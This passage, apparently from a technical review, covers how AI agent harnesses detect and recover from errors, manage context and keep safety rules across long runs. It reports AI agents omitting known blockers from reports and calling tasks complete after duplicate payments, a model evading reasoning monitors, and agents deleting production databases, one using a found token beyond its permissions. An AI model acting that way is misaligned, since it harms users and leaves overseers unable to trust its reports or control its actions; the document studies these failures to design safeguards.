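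Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by discarding suspicious answers before the vote. When the model wrote more than about 700 tokens for a single move, it was usually repeating itself without making progress, and about 10% of these long answers were wrong. Answers in the wrong format were also a sign of confusion. Here it was better to discard them and ask again than to try to repair them, as many harnesses do.

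If more than half of the answers to a step share the same mistake, extra votes make the result worse, and one such step is enough to ruin the whole task. When 60% of answers make that mistake and the rest are right, the right answer wins 23% of the time if the winner needs a lead of three votes, and only 4% if it needs a lead of eight.

Shared mistakes are common in real agent work. In METR's repeated runs, a model often failed every attempt at the same task, and voting can't help with such tasks. Copies of an agent that read the same misleading history may also reach the same false conclusion. Ten copies of the agent in the renamed-account run might well have voted to keep waiting for Alex Turner. Rewording the prompt for each copy or mixing different models, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, should make the errors less alike, but the agents would still read the same history.

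Voting also requires someone to split the task in advance. Here the researchers supplied the strategy, the size of each step and the exact information each call needed. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan, which someone debugging a complex system does not have.

Meyerson and colleagues tested automatic splitting in a small experiment. Agents proposed ways to break up a multiplication and voted on both the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication divides neatly into smaller problems with exact answers. Two good repairs to the same program may have no lines in common, so a system that votes on them needs another model to decide whether they are equivalent, and that model can also be wrong.

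### What the agent leaves out of its report

The last check on many runs is a person reading the agent's final message, which may show little sign of an earlier error. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the final step was correct on its own.

The agent may also notice a problem and not mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention known obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under "Blocker Deception", and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the company's summary of it.

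In repair calculations, an error counts as detected only if news of it reaches a person or program that can act on it. An agent that finds a file missing, works around the gap and reports that the job is done has hidden the error from the user. This behavior was a regression in a newer model, so developers can't assume that honest reporting improves along with other abilities.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. This fix is easy to implement, but it works only when the model follows the instructions. The harness already logs every failed call, so as a second safeguard it can attach a list of unresolved errors to the final message. A user who reads "report complete" would then also see that three source files were missing. The list would still leave out obstacles that raise no error, such as a web page that loads without its contents.

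A judge could look for omissions in the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. Mowshowitz also reports OpenAI's finding that, in at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose much of its value where it matters most, although monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. Tool results are better evidence of an omitted obstacle, because the log still records the missing file even if the model never mentions it.

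## Responding to errors: retry, replan, undo or stop

Once an agent or its harness detects an error, the choice is between trying again, changing the plan, undoing the damage and stopping.

### Choosing a response

A workable procedure asks these questions in order:

1. Might the call have taken effect anyway? After a timeout on a payment, nobody knows whether the money moved. The harness should find out before it repeats the call.
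2. Is the problem temporary, such as an overloaded service? The harness waits and sends the same request again.
3. Can the model repair the request? If a service has renamed a field, the harness returns the error message and the model changes the call.
4. Does the agent lack information or authority? If a service rejects its password, the agent should ask the user instead of looking for a way around the problem.
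5. If none of these applies, as in a long outage, the agent stops. It reports what it finished, what it didn't finish and what remains uncertain.

For temporary errors, the delay should grow with each attempt, so that the agent doesn't add to the load on a struggling service. A common rule is to double it. If the first delay is $d$ seconds, the total wait over $m$ retries is

$$d + 2d + 4d + \dots + 2^{m-1}d = (2^m-1)\,d$$

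If the wait starts at one second and doubles with each retry, six retries take about a minute and twelve take over an hour. Some services send a suggested waiting time with the error, in which case the harness should use that instead.

Putting an error in the wrong category can have serious consequences. Li (2026) measured this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* using LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for work such as billing customers, sending email and deploying software. LIMBO makes chosen calls fail in one of 12 ways and records every change that actually took effect. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models.

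In one test, the harness automatically retried timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors up to three times, as many programming libraries do by default. The share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Another harness retried only the two errors that meant the service hadn't carried out the request, and the share stayed at about 72%. The first harness did worse because it retried after timeouts and server errors, when the action might already have happened.

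Retrying an invalid request wastes a few calls, but giving up because of a brief overload can lose hours of work. The most dangerous mistake is probably letting the model try to fix a missing permission, because it may find a way around the restriction.

### Limits and loops

Every response to an error needs a limit that covers all the layers that can retry. If the network library, the harness and the model each make up to four attempts, one action can produce 64 requests.

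The simplest loop detector counts identical calls that return identical results. It misses an agent that rewords a failing search each time or alternates between two failing actions. It can also wrongly stop an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished. A better signal is whether the run has produced anything new, such as a passing test or a completed item on the task list.

Loops are harder to break than to notice. Wang and colleagues found repeated steps in 33 of their 95 failed runs, and Magentic-One's new plans didn't correct the false assumptions behind its loops. So after a loop, the harness should have the model state the assumption behind the repeated action and check it at the source. If the loop recurs, the agent should ask for help or stop.

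### Saved state and resuming

A run that fails at step 400 shouldn't have to start over. When a turn fails, Genkit can save the conversation up to the last completed round of tool calls. The program that called the agent can resume from there without repeating the finished calls. It can also add a new instruction, or go back to an earlier saved state and take a different course. In the Go version, the saved conversation omits any answer that the provider's safety filter blocked, so the model doesn't see that answer when it tries again.

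For actions with side effects, the harness also needs a log of steps:

```
step 212  started   pay invoice 1047, $1,200
step 212  finished  payment P-88213
step 213  started   pay invoice 1048, $950
```

The harness writes each "started" line before it sends the request. If it crashes and resumes from this log, it can skip step 212 and use the stored result. Step 213 may or may not have gone through, so the harness has to check with the payment service. If the log recorded only finished steps, step 213 would look as if it had never started, and the agent might pay the invoice twice.

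A stop command also has to reach the software that runs the tools. In Genkit's Python version, cancelling a turn only disconnects the program waiting for the answer, and the agent keeps working on the server. Developers can stop the work itself only if they run it as a background task.

### Restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

If the harness restores this agent to step 211, before either payment, the agent's history will show both invoices as unpaid, although the payment service has already paid at least one. Unless the agent checks, it will pay again. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which restored agents could repeat payments in this way. The 35 runs that they thought a restore could have saved involved no changes to outside systems.

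An outdated record can do even more damage. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped to move a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists them in a state file. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating everything again.

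Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates and copied over the old files. The agent then replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of a separate course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. To clean up the duplicates, the agent ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted the live systems, including a database with two and a half years of coursework and its automatic backups. Amazon found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

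### A payment with no confirmation

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send $1,200 to a supplier, and no answer arrives before the request times out. There are three possibilities:

- The request never reached the service, so no money moved.
- The service made the payment, but the confirmation got lost.
- The request is still in progress, and the payment will go through later.

The agent gets the same timeout whether or not the payment went through. If it sends the payment again, the supplier may be paid twice, for a total of $2,400, but if it gives up, the supplier may receive nothing.

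An idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request, solves this problem:

```
{
  "payee": "Northgate Supplies",
  "amount": 1200,
  "memo": "Invoice 1047",
  "idempotency_key": "run7-invoice1047"
}
```

The service makes the payment and stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again. The harness can therefore keep resending the request until it gets a response. This is safe even if the original request arrives after the retry, because the service makes only one payment per key.

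The protection works only if the retry carries the same key. Ordinary software can keep the request in memory and send an identical copy, but a language model writes the request again, and Wang and colleagues point out that the new version may not match the original. If the harness calculates the key from the text of the request and the model changes the memo to "Payment for invoice #1047", the key changes too, and the service pays a second time.

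Models that choose their own keys can also make the mistake of changing the key on a retry, although Li found that they rarely do. After late requests, only two retries carried a new key, for example with "-retry1" added to the end, and both produced duplicates. More often, the original request had no key, as with 56 retries, 68% of which produced duplicates. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

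Keys calculated from the request can also block legitimate actions. If an agent has to send a customer two identical $50 refunds, both requests get the same key and the service pays only one.

The harness should therefore issue one key for each intended action before the first attempt. If the model generates the same payment call again, the harness can recognise the repeat by fields such as the payee and invoice number. It should then resend the original request unchanged, because some services, including Stripe, reject a reused key if the other details differ.

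The service must also support keys. In LIMBO's standard version, only 2 of the 11 kinds of action that needed keys accepted them, and Li suspects that many real services offer even fewer. When Li added support for keys to all 11, the models attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

### Checking before retrying

Where a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether the payment exists before trying again. Strong models already do this. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models in Li's study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

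The instructions in these runs included a sentence requiring every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve.

Checking before retrying fails when the original request is still in progress. An agent might find no payment at 12:01 and pay again, and then the original payment goes through at 12:02. The six strongest models created duplicates in 56% of such runs. When the network delivered a request twice without any error, they created duplicates in 74% of runs, since nothing prompted them to check.

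Li proved that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. If an agent always pays again within, say, ten minutes when it finds no payment, then any original request that takes longer than that will cause a duplicate. Let $t_0$ be the time of the timeout, $\Delta$ the longest time the request can stay in progress after it, and $\lambda$ the delay before a new payment appears in the service's records. The agent can safely check and retry only after

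$$t = t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$$

In tests where every late request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a harness that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Agents with keys got 92% right in about one minute.

Being able to check whether an action succeeded can also create false confidence. The strongest models duplicated actions in about 30% of runs when they could look up the result, but in only 13% when they couldn't, because without a lookup they usually asked a simulated human operator. In one harness, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would verify every action before repeating it. The model then asked for help less often, and its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

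Agents rarely told the user about any of this. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Faults before, during and after a change

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how recovery depends on when a fault occurs. They ran each workflow twice with the same settings, once with a fault and once without, and measured how often the agent recovered when it had completed the fault-free version. This separates the ability to recover from the ability to do the task.

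In the main study, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When a confirmation was lost and the harness simply retried, they recovered in 43% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Of all the retried runs, 53% produced a duplicate.

Newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 80% of the fault-free runs, but with simple retries they recovered in only about 21% of cases, probably because the harness repeated the call automatically and gave them no chance to check first.

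Four of the workflows allowed a fair comparison of all three moments. The table shows how often the two newer models recovered.

| Response | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Confirmation lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a log on the agent's side only | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the service, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An agent can safely retry an action that failed before changing anything, but if the action failed partway through a change, the retry runs into what the failed attempt left behind. In one workflow, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked the next attempt.

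Checking was enough to recover only one of the four interrupted workflows. In that case, the check showed that a new cloud service already existed, so the agent could start sending traffic to it. In the other three, either the check couldn't show the partial result clearly or the agent had no permitted way to repair it. A log on the agent's side barely helped, because it records what the agent sent and not what the service did.

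None of these four workflows used a service that accepts keys, and only three of the 12 test workflows did. When the harness attached keys, the newer models recovered from lost confirmations in 33% of cases across all 12 workflows. After Sah and colleagues added support for keys to every workflow, the models recovered in 97% of cases, with no duplicates. Twelve workflows are a small sample, but the result agrees with Li's.

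### Previews, delays and compensating actions

Keys and checks keep an agent from repeating a correct action, but they don't help if the action was wrong to begin with. Dry runs, delayed commitment and compensating actions can help in that case.

| Remedy | What the service has to offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Key issued by the harness | Support for keys | Lets a wrong action through |
| Check before retrying | Up-to-date records | Misses requests still in progress |
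| Dry run | A preview of the effects | Someone has to read the preview and spot the problem |
| Delayed commitment | A waiting period and a way to cancel | Someone has to notice the mistake in time |
| Compensating action | An action that offsets the original | Some effects have no offset |

A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. Grigorev's first warning was a Terraform preview that listed far too many new resources. The later destroy command ran with automatic approval, and its preview would have listed the live database for deletion. Grigorev now reads every preview and runs destructive commands by hand.

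With delayed commitment, a service accepts a request immediately but waits before making it final. This gives people time to cancel, but it can also confuse them. Railway, a cloud hosting company, keeps deleted storage volumes for 48 hours and still lists them during that time. The user meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, took this to mean the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so listings should mark such volumes as scheduled for deletion.

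Compensating actions suit jobs that involve several services. The saga pattern, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, splits a long job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and pairs each step $T_i$ with an action $C_i$ that offsets it. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$C_{j-1},\; C_{j-2},\; \dots,\; C_1$$

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to language model agents. In its example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel in Berlin, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order, then replans the affected part of the trip. To do this, it has to store confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the model's context so that the model can't lose them.

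Compensation rarely puts everything back. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, and a follow-up email doesn't unsend the original. For the same reason, Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The compensating action can also fail. It therefore makes sense to leave steps that can't be offset, such as emailing the final itinerary to a client, until all the others have succeeded.

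There is little evidence on how well agents carry out compensation. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM with models from early 2025 on planning problems, such as rearranging a family dinner after a flight delay, but the tests involved no real bookings. UndoBench didn't test compensating actions either.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder and Railway, which hosted the database, have published accounts of the deletion.

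In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

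With a single request, the agent deleted the live database within seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too. The latest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports on Railway's behalf that the company later recovered all the data. But PocketOS had no way to reverse the loss, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

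A waiting period would have prevented most of the damage. Railway already gave users 48 hours to cancel deletions made through its website, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer that an API deletion made on 13 April was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for the API.

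The request would have failed with a token limited to the test environment. Crane says Railway didn't offer limited tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but that the setup process didn't make the choice clear.

Several other measures would not have helped. An idempotency key only stops a repeated request from taking effect again, and the agent sent this request once. Restoring the agent's saved state would not have restored the database. According to Crane, the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

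The agent treated a permission problem as a technical fault it could repair. A harness can make this less likely by pausing the run and asking the user whenever a service rejects the agent's credentials.

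## Managing context within and across sessions

According to Crane, the agent that deleted the PocketOS database had been instructed not to run destructive commands. An instruction affects a run only if it is in the model's input and the model acts on it, and both become less certain as the history grows. Context management is meant to keep the input short without losing anything important, but every way of shortening it discards some information.

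### Why length hurts before the window is full

Extra text can make a model less accurate long before its context window is full, so a bigger window may not remove the need to manage context. Many models now accept a million tokens, and *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025) describes the hope that developers could put every tool, document and instruction into the prompt and leave the rest to the model.

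Two studies made the problems models have with long inputs widely known. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that models used facts near the start or end of a long input better than facts in the middle. *Context Rot* (2025), from the database company Chroma, found that accuracy fell as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. The models in both studies are several generations old.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the decline. Today's language models relate every token in the input to every other token, so an input of $n$ tokens contains about $n^2$ pairs. An input ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs, which makes it harder for the model to pick out the ones that matter. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic expects precision to fall gradually as the input gets longer.

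Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, measured the effect of length in newer models. They wrote 103 scenarios in which a user gives an agent a task and a safety rule, talks about other things, and later asks the agent to resume the task. In one scenario, the agent has to get approval before it deletes any email. The researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule at the end. They ran each version five times. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

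| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User repeats the rule | 89.3% safe, 1.0% unsafe | 88.7% safe, 1.0% unsafe |
| Rule appears only earlier | 90.3% safe, 1.0% unsafe | 76.3% safe, 12.4% unsafe |

A run is "safe" if the agent completed the task without breaking the rule, and "unsafe" if it completed the task but broke the rule. In the remaining runs, the agent didn't complete the task.

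Unsafe completions became twelve times as common when the conversation was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Length did almost no harm if the user repeated the rule, and not repeating it did no harm in a short conversation. For all seven models in the study, leaving the rule unrepeated lowered the rate of safe completions by 5 to 37 percentage points more in long conversations than in short ones.

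The long conversations were only about 6,000 tokens, which would fill 3% of a 200,000-token window, and the rule was still in the model's input. The experiment tests only whether agents follow an earlier rule. Performance may decline more or less on other tasks that use a long history.

### Five ways to shorten the history

*Context engineering* (He, 2026) shows how quickly a context window can fill. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to compare eight reviews of species used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. By its fifth call to the model, the input had reached 335,279 tokens, 96.3% of which was text from the files. With a 200,000-token window, the run would have stopped after the third call.

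Suppose the same agent has to read 40 documents of this size with a 200,000-token window. Its instructions take 1,000 tokens, and it writes a 600-token note on each document before it opens the next. Keeping the full history would take 1.66 million tokens, more than eight times the window, so the run would stop at the fifth document.

The lightest remedy is to clear old tool results. The harness replaces each old result with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call, so the context still shows that the file was read, and the model can open it again. By default, Anthropic's platform starts clearing when the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the latest three results. With these settings, the input in the example would never exceed about 147,000 tokens.

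Clearing old tool results works for files the agent can reread, but not for a web page that has since changed or a screen the agent has since altered. It also leaves the agent's own statements in place, so if the agent misread a document, the mistake stays in the history after the text that would have exposed it is gone. If the harness strictly keeps only the last three results, an agent that opens four documents in one round could lose the first before the model has read it.

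Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary. Anthropic's version starts by default when the context reaches 150,000 tokens. In Claude Code, the model summarises the full history, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently.

The summary loses exact wording and the order of events, and it may drop a detail that matters later. Anthropic observes that, with memory in general, an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. Repeated compaction makes this worse because the losses compound, as per-step errors do.

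The agent with 40 documents would compact its history after every four, or ten times in all. If a detail from the first document had a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it would have a 60% chance of reaching the final report. This estimate is probably too low for important facts, since a detail that made it into one summary is more likely to make it into the next. Anthropic advises developers to start with a compaction prompt that keeps everything relevant, test it on complex runs, and only then trim it.

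In a context reset, a more drastic alternative to compaction, the harness starts a new agent with an empty context window and a handoff file that describes the current state and the next steps. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Resets stopped this behavior, but compaction didn't. The drawback of a reset is that the new agent starts without any information that the handoff file omits.

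An agent can also avoid filling its context window by fetching material only when needed. It keeps file paths, saved queries and web links in its history, and loads the contents in small pieces. Claude Code, for example, can read the first or last lines of a large file without loading the rest. In a related technique, programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that makes many tool calls and returns only the relevant result.

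Fetching on demand is slower than loading material in advance, and the agent finds only what it looks for. If a contract's penalty clause is labeled "liquidated damages" and the agent searches for "penalty", it may miss the clause. Hexaware's *Your Context Window Is Lying to You* describes mixed results from LOCA-bench, a test of agents with growing histories. The best techniques, especially programmatic tool calling, raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but simpler ones sometimes lowered it.

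Subagents do the reading in separate context windows. The main agent gives each subagent one piece of the work, and the subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. The main agent gets the conclusions without the evidence, so it can't easily detect when a subagent has misread something. The main agent's instructions to a subagent can also get garbled, as in some of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

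Finally, developers can train a model to fold its own history. The model uses one command to open a branch for a subtask and another to close it. When the branch closes, the harness replaces its steps with a short result the model wrote. Training rewards the model when the whole task succeeds, so it can learn which details later steps tend to need. But what it learns depends on the training tasks. Training on questions with short factual answers, for example, does little to teach a model to preserve a rule about whom to notify before a deletion.

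The table compares these methods on the 40 documents, assuming one model call per document, 5,000-token compaction summaries, 3,000-token excerpts, and 1,500-token results from subagents and folded branches.

| Method | Largest input to the main agent | Total input over the run | Material available for the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a large enough window | 1.66 million | 34 million | Everything |
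| Clearing all but three results | 147,000 | 5.3 million | Notes and three documents |
| Compaction at 150,000 tokens | 172,000 | 4.4 million | One summary, rewritten ten times |
| Fetching excerpts only | 144,000 | 3.0 million | Notes and 40 excerpts |
| Folding after each document | 101,000 | 2.9 million | 40 short results |
| One subagent per document | 61,000 | 1.7 million | 40 short results |

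The total is so large without context management because every call resends the whole history. Subagents do best partly because the documents in this example can be read independently. Debugging a program is harder to divide among subagents, because each finding changes what the agent should look at next.

All five methods also have to deal with past mistakes. *Context Engineering*, a collection of notes for developers, lists keeping errors in the context as one of the principles behind the agent Manus. That seems to conflict with the finding by Sinha and colleagues that wrong answers in a model's history cause more wrong answers. The two are compatible if the harness keeps a short record of what failed and why, and removes the long stretch of faulty work around it.

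### Carrying work between sessions

A job that lasts for days usually runs over several sessions. Each session starts with an empty context window, so the agent has only the information that earlier sessions saved. ZenML's summary of Anthropic's work reports that agents that lost their memory between sessions left features incomplete, repeated work or declared the project finished too early.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* proposes two kinds of session. The first turns the user's request into a set of files. Each later session reads the files, works on one feature and leaves the program in working order for the next session. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) published, Anthropic staff list the files as a requirement list, a progress file, a record of every version of the code and a script that starts the program. An entry in the requirement list might look like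 this:

```
{
  "feature": "User can delete a saved search",
  "test": "Delete a search, reload the page, check it is gone",
  "passes": false
}
```

The list makes it harder for an agent to stop before the work is done, because at the start of a new session it can see which features haven't passed their tests. The staff chose JSON for the list because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

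Requirements can be very detailed. Anthropic's post on harness design describes an application-building harness in which a coding agent and a testing agent agreed in writing, before each stretch of work, on what would count as done. Their agreement for building a game's level editor had 27 criteria.

Progress notes hold information that the requirement list can't. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a program that predicts the properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent kept a file with the current status, finished tasks, accuracy at key points and known limitations. It also listed failed approaches and why they failed. One sample entry names an equation solver that couldn't handle the problem and the one that replaced it. Without such entries, later sessions repeat the same failed approaches.

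The version history shows what the agent changed, even if its notes are wrong. Mishra-Sharma recommends that the agent save a version after each meaningful piece of work, and only if the existing tests still pass. A later session can then return to a version that worked, although this restores only the files and doesn't undo the agent's changes to outside systems.

The record is only as reliable as the tests behind it. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent tested its program with a single set of cosmological values, so a passing test gave little evidence that the program worked for other values. The finished program agreed with the reference program to within 1% on its main outputs, but it was not accurate enough in every case for scientists to rely on.

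Agents can also carry notes from one task to another. Anthropic's memory tool gives the model a folder that persists between sessions, where it can read, create, edit and delete files. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the stored memories. Dreaming can update the memories automatically or leave the changes for a person to review.

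### Checking notes against the actual work

These files share a weakness, which is that the agent that did the work usually writes them. If it wrongly believes that a feature works, the next session starts with that belief as a fact. *LongHorizon-Harness* tries to prevent this by letting only checked facts into the notes. It divides each round of work between three roles, usually played by the same model:

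1. A manager reads the original task and the notes. It chooses one subtask and writes down the goal, the limits and the conditions for success. It can't see or touch the computer itself.
2. An executor carries out the subtask in an empty window and reports what it did. The harness then discards the rest of its history.
3. An auditor, also with an empty window, inspects the files, programs or screen. It can read but not change anything, and it has to find its own evidence for each claim in the executor's report.
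4. The manager updates the notes from the audit. It marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor found clean evidence for it.

The cycle repeats up to 25 times. It ends early if the task is complete, if no permitted action would help, or if the agent needs something from the user.

In one test, an agent had to collect evidence about a video call, but a dialog box in one of the programs stopped responding. An ordinary agent noticed this but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the notes recorded the failed attempt and the missing evidence, and later executors collected that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

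| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop programs and commands) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (commands only) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (office work on a desktop) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
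| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the 108 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not reported |

The WeaveBench result is the most convincing, because both versions used the same model and ran it through Claude Code. Some of the gain may come from doing more work, since the new harness used over twice as many tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Terminal-Bench the new harness did better with fewer tokens.

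The OSWorld results are weaker evidence. The ordinary agent could use only the mouse and keyboard there, while the new harness could also run commands. With Opus 4.7, the harness completed eight tasks that the ordinary agent failed, and failed three that the ordinary agent completed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

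The study didn't remove the auditor, the separate notes or the empty windows one at a time, so its results don't show which matters most. On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 59% to 89% in system administration but fell from 79% to 67% in data science and from 92% to 75% in mathematics. The last two groups contain only eight and four tasks, so the falls may not be real. But they fit the study's explanation that auditing helps when the result is visible, such as an installed program. If success depends on a hidden threshold, an auditor that misunderstands the requirement will confirm a wrong answer.

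The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens and the manager at most 8%. The harness's effect on total token use depended on the model. On 17 game tasks, Qwen used three times as many tokens with the harness as without it, while Opus 4.7 used a third fewer, probably because it needed fewer rounds to pass the auditor's checks.

### Rules from earlier in the conversation

Notes about progress may omit the user's safety rules. Shen and colleagues measured how agents overlook safety rules stated earlier in a long history, a failure they call GHOST ("Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns"). They count a case only if the agent obeys the rule when the user repeats it but completes the same task unsafely when the rule appears only in the history. This excludes cases where the agent can't do the task or wouldn't obey the rule even when reminded.

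By this definition, the rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval: 6.4% to 17.1%). For the other six models, it ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B. No attacker was involved, and the conversations in between were harmless.

GPT-5.5 almost always obeyed the unrepeated rule after a short conversation, so the wording of the request doesn't explain the violations, even though leaving the rule out could suggest that the user no longer wants it. Every scenario contains a rule that the agent might forget, so 11.5% is not the rate for everyday tasks.

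Even a modest rate of unsafe outcomes adds up when a user keeps returning to the same agent. If 12.4% of resumed tasks end unsafely and the cases are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one of ten such tasks will end unsafely.

Shen and colleagues extend this argument to risks that change over time. Let $h_k$ be the chance that the agent breaks a rule at its $k$-th opportunity, given that it hasn't done so before. Suppose $h_k$ never falls below some number $\epsilon_k$. The chance of getting through $n$ opportunities without a violation is then at most

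$$(1-\epsilon_1)(1-\epsilon_2)\cdots(1-\epsilon_n) \;\le\; e^{-(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\dots+\epsilon_n)}$$

If the sum of the $\epsilon_k$ grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the agent will eventually break a rule with probability 1. The agent may never break one if the sum stays finite, which requires the risk to fall fast enough. The table shows three examples.

| Risk at the $k$-th opportunity | No violation in 100 | No violation in 1,000 | No violation in 1 million | No violation ever |
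|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% divided by $k$ | 59% | 47% | 24% | 0 |
| 10% divided by $k^2$ | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The proof is sound and doesn't require the opportunities to be independent. But it assumes that the risk has a lower bound of this kind, and the experiments don't measure how the risk changes from one opportunity to the next. Real agents also run for a limited time. In the second row, a violation is certain in the long run, yet the agent still has a 24% chance of getting through a million opportunities without one. The argument gives developers a practical goal, which is to build a check that keeps lowering the risk or one that stops the violation before it happens.

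Their remedy, STAR-Guard, combines a reminder with a check before the action runs:

1. When the user states a rule, a model stores it outside the history in three parts: where it applies (email), what triggers it (deletion) and what it requires (the user's approval).
2. When a new task arrives, a model looks for stored rules that fit, and the harness adds them to the request.
3. Before each action, ordinary code checks it against those rules. If the action would break one, the code first tries to carry out the missing step, such as asking for approval, and then checks again. If that isn't possible, it blocks the action.

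With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 completed no tasks unsafely, and its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. That is better than the 88.7% it managed when the user repeated the rule. The researchers tested the two layers separately, along with several alternatives, on Qwen3.5-4B:

| Method | Safe completions | Unsafe completions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder in the prompt | 50.5% | 28.0% |
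| Keyword search of the history | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Summarising method (VerIFY-Summarize) | 56.9% | 35.3% |
| STAR-Guard, restating rules only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| STAR-Guard, checking actions only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| STAR-Guard, both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

Either layer alone removed most of the unsafe completions, and using both mainly helped the agent finish more tasks. The general reminder barely helped, which suggests the model needs the specific rule. The summarising method completed more tasks but didn't make the agent safer, so developers who rely on compaction should store safety rules separately.

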